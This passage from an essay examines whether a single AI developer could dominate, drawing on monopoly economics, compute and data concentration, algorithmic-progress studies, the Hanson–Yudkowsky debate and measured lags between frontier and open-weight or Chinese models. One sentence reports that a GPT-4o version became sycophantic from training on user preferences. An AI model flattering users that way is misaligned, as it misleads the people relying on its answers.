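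McCluskey also suspects that dividing a system into modules matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. He suggested self-driving cars as a test. If Drexler was broadly right, a car's main driving software should combine more than ten separately trained models. McCluskey searched briefly but did not find a clear answer.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson answers that these critics treat the history of business and software as irrelevant because they imagine AI as one unified thing. Beginners often overestimate how easy it is to build a large software system without much structure. Even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure, he writes, and systems with a much wider scope will need more. Particular kinds of technology have many times become more integrated or less integrated, and he sees no sign of a general trend towards integration.

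This is a fair warning against extrapolating from a few successes of end-to-end training. It is less useful for judging who would own the result, because a system with a lot of internal structure can still belong to one company.

### After large language models

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later EA Forum post, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author had taken the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

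Drexler accepted much of this in his four-year retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his earlier argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complex than a set of services.

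He kept the rest of his view. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which makes them cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. In a more recent article on his site *AI Prospects*, he argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with several components have become dominant.

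The idea of separate services still holds in this case, but who owns the general model matters much more. In the kidney programme, the suppliers that rank proteins, design molecules, predict toxicity and plan the trial might all have built their services on the same company's model. The drug company would see four independent businesses, but the model's owner could raise the price for all of them, cut one of them off, or start selling a competing service. If several developers offered models of similar quality, or if anyone could download one, the suppliers could switch, and no single owner would have much power over them.

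## The case that computing power and customers matter more than the algorithm

A universal learning algorithm might become available to everyone. Domingos thinks that whoever discovers the master algorithm would release it as open-source software, according to *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, a strategy+business review of his book. Yet in *Why Businesses Embrace Machine Learning*, an excerpt from the same book, Domingos (2015) also expects machine learning to concentrate power in the companies with the best algorithms and the most data. These expectations are consistent, because an algorithm that every company has gives none of them an advantage. On this view, computing power, data and customers would still be scarce, so they would determine which companies win.

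The AI industry has several layers, and one can be competitive while another is not. A few firms build the machines that make chips, and others design or manufacture the chips. Cloud companies fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI use that power to train models, and deployers build the models into products. A company that controls a lower layer could have power over everyone above it, even if there are many developers.

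### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more. Write C(Q) for the total cost of producing a quantity Q. The formal condition, which Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, set out before arguing that AI does not fit it, is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of dividing the output between two firms.

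Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to serve each unit of use, such as a long batch of questions. The average cost of a unit is $1 plus a share of the training cost. That comes to $2 for a company that sells one billion units and $11 for one that sells 100 million, even if their models are equally good. At a price of $3, the larger company makes a profit of $1 billion and the smaller one loses $8 on every unit. If two equal firms split the billion units, each has an average cost of $3, and together they spend $1 billion more than a single firm would because they pay for two training runs.

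This can deter rivals from starting. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone built a second one, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory.

In a 2023 Brookings paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that high training costs and very low running costs push the market towards natural monopoly. They added that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. This point matters most for a general-purpose learner, because one investment in it can bring returns in law, medicine and programming. In a 2024 RAND study, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk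 drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce models, and applied them to the market at the time.

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the sales. A year later, in a new version of their paper called *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra described the market as very dynamic, but they still saw a risk that it would tip towards monopoly. *Neural Network Effects*, INET's summary of their research, gives three reasons for that risk: the compute used in frontier models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year for 15 years, public text was running out, and few people could build such systems. Goldstein and Salib point out that these studies came before reinforcement learning became a main source of progress, and before the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower can get close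 to the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to the natural-monopoly argument is that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. If the company in the example sold 100 billion units, its average cost would be $1.01. If two firms split that market equally, each would have an average cost of $1.02, and hardly anyone would notice the waste. For a real case, they take an outside guess of $1 billion for training GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users, and more than $13 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. On those figures, a second training run would raise the cost of supplying the market from $6 billion to $7 billion, about 17%. Customers might well accept that in return for a choice of suppliers.

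This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully support the essay's title. With a fixed training cost and a constant cost per unit, one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two at any scale, so the larger market is still formally a natural monopoly, though one that matters much less. The $1 billion also leaves out much of what a developer spends. Goldstein and Salib themselves think the losses at frontier companies come mostly from research, development and growth, and a rival must match much of that spending every year to stay at the frontier.

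The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief, notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task than earlier systems. As agents spread, running models makes up a larger share of the total cost. This weakens the natural monopoly among developers but makes the owners of the computing hardware more important.

### The data loop

Customers can also strengthen a leading company by supplying it with data. Domingos describes a loop in which "whoever has the most customers accumulates the most data", uses the data to train the best model, and so wins more customers. In web search, for example, people can easily switch from Google to Bing, but they stay with Google because it has more experience of what people want, even if Bing's technology is just as good. A new search engine would start with no data at all. Google's revenue was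 then about $50 billion a year, and Domingos estimated that each 1% improvement in predicting clicks might be worth another half a billion dollars.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, worried that AI would also concentrate power in industries that do not sell technology. In *AI Concentrates Power and Wealth*, a letter written during the Covid-19 pandemic, he wrote that retailers who had moved online were collecting data, using AI to improve sales and becoming more powerful. Shops that had lost their customers had no money to invest in AI and fell further behind. He expected a few winners to dominate many industries in this way. The evidence so far is mixed. OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found that firms which adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, but that AI patenting was associated with faster growth in markups,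 the gap between a firm's prices and its costs.

How far the loop goes depends on how much each new customer's data improves the system. Suppose a system's error rate halves whenever its data quadruples. A leader with four times as much data as its rival might make mistakes 5% of the time, against 10% for the rival, and many customers would notice. Once both have a hundred times more data, the rates are 0.5% and 1%. The leader still has four times as much data, but fewer people would choose it for its lower error rate. In 2015 Domingos saw no sign of such a limit, because recommendations from Amazon and Netflix were still crude.

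*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes the loop in a mathematical model of competing developers and describes it as a way for the market to tip. The model assumes that a developer's stock of data grows with its number of users, so it helps to explain what the loop would do but is not evidence that the loop is strong in practice.

Goldstein and Salib think the advantage of having more customers is weak for language models. Engineers can write practice problems and build virtual environments for reinforcement learning without any customers. Chatbot users also gain little from other people using the same chatbot, unlike people on a social network. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

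They allow for a possible exception in work like an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching real repairs on video and telling a person what to do. This exception could be large, because a lot of valuable work has no answer that a program can check. A developer whose agents already do such work for thousands of customers could see where those agents fail, if its contracts allow it.

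### What the deployer learns

Experience can also tie a customer to a developer without making the developer's model any better. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this in a theoretical two-period market. In the first period, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, from providing documentation to letting people download the weights. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, pays to adapt the model to its product. As people use the product, the deployer's staff learn what the model is good at and how it tends to fail, so the same family of models becomes cheaper to adapt. In the second period, a rival developer appears and the deployer decides whether to switch. The underlying model's quality stays the same throughout, so this loop differs from the one Domingos describes.

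Suppose it costs a deployer $1 million to adapt an unfamiliar model, but only $300,000 to adapt the next version of a model it knows. A rival with an equally good model would have to be at least $700,000 cheaper in other ways to win the business.

Openness has two effects here. Published tools and settings encourage the deployer to use the model now, but they also make it easier to move to a rival later. Xu and colleagues find that the established developer's best strategy depends on how strong the learning is:

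- If learning is weak, keeping the deployer is not worth the cost. The developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave.
- If learning is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching is harder.
- If learning is very strong, the developer charges a low fee to build up the deployer's experience. It can then be somewhat more open again, because that experience keeps the deployer from leaving.

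A fairly open model can therefore be part of a strategy for keeping customers, and a law that requires full openness can backfire. A developer in the third position could no longer hold on to the deployer, so it would have no reason to keep its fee low. The higher fee could discourage the deployer from adapting the model at all, and sometimes that harm would outweigh the benefit of easier switching later. The problem can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to the new model. Anyone assessing how locked in deployers are therefore needs to know how much of that experience carries over in practice.

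### Who holds each layer

The AI industry is most concentrated near the bottom of its supply chain. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to the OECD's policy brief. That share may be out of date. Goldstein and Salib report that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, though its profit margins were still high when they wrote in early 2026.

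They consider chips and cloud computing substantially more concentrated than AI models. In advanced manufacturing, they single out TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, and ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits. A company that designs its own chip to avoid Nvidia still needs a factory to make it, so more competition among designers may not reduce the manufacturers' power.

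The three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. That figure includes ordinary business such as website hosting, so it is only a rough guide to who owns AI compute. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, but the words it quotes from him are about cloud capacity in the United States.

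Recent investment gives little reason to think that ownership is spreading. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. *After the AI Crash* (2026) gives a similar figure, about $700 billion, for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but few other companies could invest anywhere near this much.

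There is much more competition among developers. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with at least one such model rose from two to eight in three years, and they usually hold that position for only a few months. But a cheap, fairly modest model can qualify, so these eight developers are not necessarily all close to having the best model. Goldstein and Salib say three or four developers are at the very front. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

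Figures for sales and users are harder to find, and the OECD says the same about market shares. Goldstein and Salib cite a news report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026 and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September recap of its DevDay conference, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. Google's success fits the view that existing customers matter, since it could promote Gemini to people who already used its search engine and phones. OpenAI started with no customers, so its success fits that view less well.

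It is still unclear who will dominate the products built on these models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that it depends on who controls the infrastructure that new products need. The OECD similarly worries that companies working in several layers at once can favour their own products or bundle them. The suppliers in the kidney-drug example would be even more exposed if the model's owner also owned the data centre that ran their services.

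### Are models becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product that buyers consider much the same whoever sells it, so sellers have to compete on price. If AI models are becoming commodities, developers will struggle to turn technical leads into lasting profits.

Falling prices are the most direct support for the argument. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Goldstein and Salib give the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens in 2025. That August, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25.

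These figures show that a given level of quality gets cheaper, but the newest models can still be expensive. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, launched at the same price for input tokens that OpenAI once charged for o3. The total bill can also rise as token prices fall. If tokens become 80% cheaper but an agent uses 20 times as many to do a job, the job costs four times as much.

Goldstein and Salib would reply that a developer can charge a high price only until others catch up, which they expect to happen soon and at low cost. They even think a little temporary market power is useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. A market with a few leaders, and followers who can catch up soon and at low cost, might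 be near that level of competition.

Switching is probably easy for someone who only asks a chatbot questions, but harder for the deployers that Xu and colleagues describe. Goldstein and Salib add that a monopoly is unlikely because some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, while others prefer ChatGPT. This is a reasonable argument against a monopoly, but also against calling models a commodity, because each developer can charge somewhat more if customers care about the differences.

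The industry's history may be the best evidence against this case. In 2017, Google had just invented the transformer, and it had plenty of money and some of the largest data centres in the world. If compute and customers decided everything, Google should have won easily, but OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Better methods can make up for a smaller supply of chips. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms have driven most recent gains, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

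The newcomers still needed money and computing power from large technology companies. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reports that Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of their capital on computing power from these same investors. By February 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic had a reported value of $60.6 billion. Amazon therefore gained as both a shareholder and a supplier, although it did not build the leading model.

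Grogan makes the strongest version of the commodity argument. He holds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reached the frontier, and that companies building applications are displacing model developers. The first claim goes too far, since the best open-weight models are still some months behind. But even if he were right about both, the owners of compute could make a lot of money, because customers would have to pay for the machines that run the models even if every model were free. The AI Now Institute argues for this reason in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in the best position to profit from AI. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, likewise find that people use open models far more than they did two years earlier, but that compute is still the main bottleneck.

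Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which most of the value goes to users. In their scenario, the world economy reaches $672 trillion a year in 2045, and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps profits down to 1% of revenue, roughly what American grocery stores earn. Each company would earn $100 billion a year in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today. Goldstein and Salib warn that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains.

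They also say that the four companies would still be immensely powerful, a point that deserves more attention than they give it. Low profits limit how much money the owners can take out, but not what a company that carries out about 1.5% of the world's economic activity could do by refusing to serve a government or cutting off an industry.

ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* notes that regulators have spent several years investigating, and that lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition are still hard to find. The OECD accepts that developers compete hard today but thinks the market could become concentrated over time, as search engines and social media did.

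### What a crash would do

Much of this competition depends on investors continuing to fund it. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026), Wheeler warned that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The way companies pay for AI makes this plausible. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their investment out of large profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have had much smaller revenues, and investors expected them to raise money by selling shares to the public or to sovereign wealth funds in the Middle East. A developer that took in $30 billion a year and spent $50 billion would have to cut its research or find a buyer if investors stopped covering the difference. A cloud company with profits from advertising or retail could keep spending, and it would be an obvious buyer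 if it already owned part of the developer and supplied its compute.

Earlier infrastructure booms often left behind something that many people could use. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread those benefits are missing this time, whether the cloud companies stay profitable or consolidate after a bust. It identifies one possible counterweight, open-weight models, which would remain available after a crash and could support new products.

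A crash might also hurt the largest firms. Fortune wrote that investors had "until recently" taken comfort from these firms paying for the boom out of profits, which suggests that this was becoming less reassuring. If the firms had borrowed heavily, they might have to sell data centres instead of buying rivals, and newcomers could buy chips cheaply. Competition authorities could also block takeovers, but that would be much harder once a developer was about to run out of money, because it might otherwise close.

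## Whether progress comes from one general method and in large steps

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much of the progress in AI comes from a few big discoveries rather than many small ones, and about whether one general method does better than systems designed for a single field. Later evidence can test both questions. A company that made a big discovery about a general method could get far ahead in many fields at once. If the gains are small, or help in only one field, rivals have a better chance of keeping up.

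### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without the records of human games that the original AlphaGo had started from. After three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky thought this counted strongly for his side. As he understood Hanson, an AI could not advance suddenly because it would first need the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Go players had centuries of openings and tactics, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, where he works, he added that on Hanson's view a single laboratory should not be able to get far ahead, since adapting AI to a new field should take many components that other companies can also get. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.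 If nobody else could build it, he wrote, then Google had chips that others could not get, or DeepMind's staff had a rare skill at making existing ideas work, or both.

If rare skill is the explanation, it would support the case for a single winner with a secret method, whereas special chips would support the case that compute matters more than the algorithm.

Hanson replied that one big gain in AI, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also said that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge, and Go is a narrow task. This seems right, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Most work is not like that. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with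 hidden information, started by imitating human players.

### Counting citations

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what would change his mind, short of the world ending. Hanson proposed testing whether a few machine learning papers collect an unusually large share of the field's citations, as they should if machine learning advances in larger steps than other fields.

Hanson started from a finding about science in general. Dividing each paper's citation count c by the average count c₀ for its discipline and year gives nearly the same distribution of c/c₀ in most disciplines. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 5 is about as rare as one with 400 in a field that averages 40. He predicted that machine learning would fit the same curve.

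Nobody appears to have published the comparison for machine learning, and a result would settle little. Hanson himself noted that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. A field with one enormous discovery would then have the same citation curve as a field whose best paper was modest. He thought this unlikely, but it would explain why most disciplines share a curve in the data.

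Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, so citations would be unequal even if all papers were equally valuable. One of the most cited papers in machine learning introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, but in experiments described below, choosing a better method of this kind gained less than a factor of two. Small advances can also add up to a sudden jump. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many improvements that each added nothing to the yield of any weapon until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

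### Where the gains came from

A better test is to measure the gains themselves. A new method that needs only 1/f as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance has a compute-equivalent gain of f. In 2024, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and several colleagues estimated from published results that language models had a compute-equivalent gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

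They began with a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving to the transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, the type of network that developers mostly used for language before 2017. The complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient.

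At that scale, nearly all of the estimated 22,000-fold gain was unaccounted for. Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, and found that the gap between them widened as the networks grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

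The other large gain came from fixing a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger network and more text, and the rule gave too little to the text. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a rule named after their model Chinchilla. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one exception to a general pattern in which developers keep such settings close to the best values. By 2023 the correction was worth a factor of 3.7, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted came to 2.6. With rounding, the total is

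352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. The transformer then accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, or 88% together with the Chinchilla correction. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data or from many small, unmeasured improvements. Even if small improvements supplied all of the missing factor, the two large changes would still account for a little over 70% of the full gain.

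This counts against Hanson's claim that most of the value in innovation lies in small steps. He told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and the transformer looks like such an innovation.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from networks thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two growth rates by 25% in each direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress, but the exact figures could change a lot. They also ran no experiments on data and covered no innovations after 2023.

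Older evidence suggests more gradual progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In that survey, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and they mostly came in small steps, fairly smoothly over the years.

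Both findings could be true, since a single discovery can look like steady progress if its value grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Although nothing new is invented during the series, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

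### How a public method can widen a gap

Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scale favour developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would give a 32-fold gain in that time. For developers at the frontier, better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of thousands.

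Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, and both adopt a new method on the day a university publishes it. If the method makes the small developer's compute 5 times as effective and the large developer's 50 times as effective, the large developer's advantage grows from a hundredfold to a thousandfold, even though it neither discovered the method nor kept it secret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing if a developer lacks the training compute to use them.

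Compute also helps laboratories find such methods. An idea that would be extremely valuable at full scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, so a laboratory with only enough compute for small tests may reject it.

The same pattern makes a sudden takeover less likely. The inventor of a method that improves with scale has to buy the compute before getting the full benefit. Google published the transformer in 2017, and much of its value appeared over the following years, when OpenAI and everyone else had it too. This very large advance in ideas therefore raised capability gradually.

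It is less clear how much of today's measured progress depends on growing budgets. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. Had it tried the new methods at the old budget, it might have found a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons only between models trained a short time apart, which would keep the overstatement small. That is plausible, but companies have not published the figures that would confirm it.

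### Progress since 2023

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to 1,324 scores by 179 more recent models on 38 benchmarks, with one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. They then estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of six each year, with a plausible range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate assumes that gains do not depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important gains do.

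The same data suggest a large step in about April 2024, when the best models began improving 1.95 times as fast as before. This could be noise, since the method detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration and notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

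Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data that help to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index with their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. These figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Reinforcement learning was therefore a second big step, and it gave OpenAI a lead for a while. In a late-2026 post in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed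 out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

Since then progress has been fast but fairly even. Anthropic's 2026 models Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4. A company can move quickly without any one release being a large step.

The size of Anthropic's training runs fits Kaplan's view that better algorithms drove most of the recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that. If so, bigger training runs cannot be the main reason for this year's progress, though they may have been before 2023.

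Developers still need compute. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that they use huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A rival that learned the finished recipe might train a similar model fairly cheaply, but finding the next recipe would cost it far more.

### General models and specialists

A general method can succeed even when the best models it produces are specialized. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry, can do little else. But it is a neural network that uses the same kind of attention mechanism as a transformer. A company with a much better way of training such networks could benefit even in fields where the best model is specialized.

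In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems scored 28 points out of 42. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, scored 35 working in ordinary English. It had received extra training in mathematical reasoning, so the result favours a general model with specialist preparation.

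*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are also getting better quickly at the work of AI research, much of which is programming, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The natural sciences are more mixed, because much of their evidence is measurements rather than text, which gives systems like AlphaFold an advantage.

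Ho and colleagues also provide some evidence that different skills improve together. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their single number for capability explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because newer models tend to be better at everything, and almost any set of scores that rise over time will be correlated. Two companies using much the same method also ended up with different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

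Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* for combining many models with different strengths, including small specialised ones. Their system has "judge" models that rate other models on qualities such as accuracy or knowledge of law, and a "router" that sends each request to the model the judges rate best for it. A legal question might go to a small model that its maker keeps up to date with recent cases. They argue that a specialist is easier to test and repair, whereas fixing a general model in one field often makes it worse in another. They hope this would let small developers compete, because a developer would get customers with a good model for one job, without having to build a chatbot that does everything. Many of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells routers.

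Some of their analogies are weak. They cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which two people produce more by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. That holds because each person's time is limited, but the owner of a general model can run more copies. The theory still gives a reason to save compute by sending easy questions to a model that needs less of it. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group of fairly reliable voters is almost always right if their mistakes are independent, but models trained on much the same text often make the same mistakes.

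Their practical case is better. If Claude is stronger at code and Gemini at images, a customer who can switch between them for each request gets better results than one who uses either alone. Being able to switch also limits both companies' power, though the owner of a popular service for routing requests between models could become powerful, like the owner of a search engine.

### What each debater got right

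In 2023 a blogger scored the predictions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate that events had tested by then. The blogger credited Yudkowsky with predicting that Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge that Hanson admired, would not lead to powerful AI, and that AI would arrive before working simulations of scanned human brains. Hanson got credit for predicting that AI designs would converge, as most technologies do after an early period of variety, and that an improvement to one system would then help others. The blogger also judged Hanson much closer on the importance of hardware and gave him a small lead overall, though several readers disputed individual scores.

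Later results move some of these scores towards Yudkowsky. He had guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. The blogger doubted this because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as the product of hundreds of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues have since traced most of the measured gain in pretraining to two changes, and reinforcement learning has added another. Kaplan also gives algorithms more credit than they had in 2023. But Yudkowsky still badly underestimated the compute needed. A machine doing a hundred billion operations a second, roughly a desktop computer of 2008, would need about three million years to do 10^25 operations, a tenth of Kaplan's ceiling. Yudkowsky was guessing about running a mind on such a machine, which takes far less compute than training one, but the mind would still have to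 be trained.

Both were partly right about the role of human knowledge. The best models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect, and then improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did.

Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that a fairly compact method can produce skill in many fields, and that a few discoveries can matter far more than the rest. Hanson was right that such discoveries spread. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction were public from the start, and if nostalgebraist is right, the gains from reasoning models took little more than a year to reach Anthropic. The first two premises of the single-winner argument have held up better than Hanson expected, so the argument now depends mostly on whether an owner can do without suppliers, keep a secret and use its lead before rivals catch up.

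## How quickly rivals catch up

Under Bostrom's condition, whether there is a single winner depends on how the time the leader needs to become unstoppable compares with L, the time by which the nearest rival trails. No developer has become unstoppable, so nobody knows how long that takes. But several organisations measure L for models that outsiders can test, and it has mostly been a matter of months.

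### How long the lag is

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 7-point gap represents about six months of progress.

The top developers are closer together than that. In Epoch AI's data from late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. That spread amounts to less than three months of progress, and the three scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Meta was close behind at 155.1. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

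Open-weight and Chinese models trail by more. To measure these gaps, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page adds two updates from autumn 2026.

| Who trails whom | Lag in months | Basis | Period | Source |
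|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch index | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | 4 to 7 | Hacking tests | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | About 7 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | 6 to 7 | Epoch's hacking index | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch index | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
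| DeepSeek V4 behind American | About 8 | Nine benchmarks | May 2026 | CAISI |

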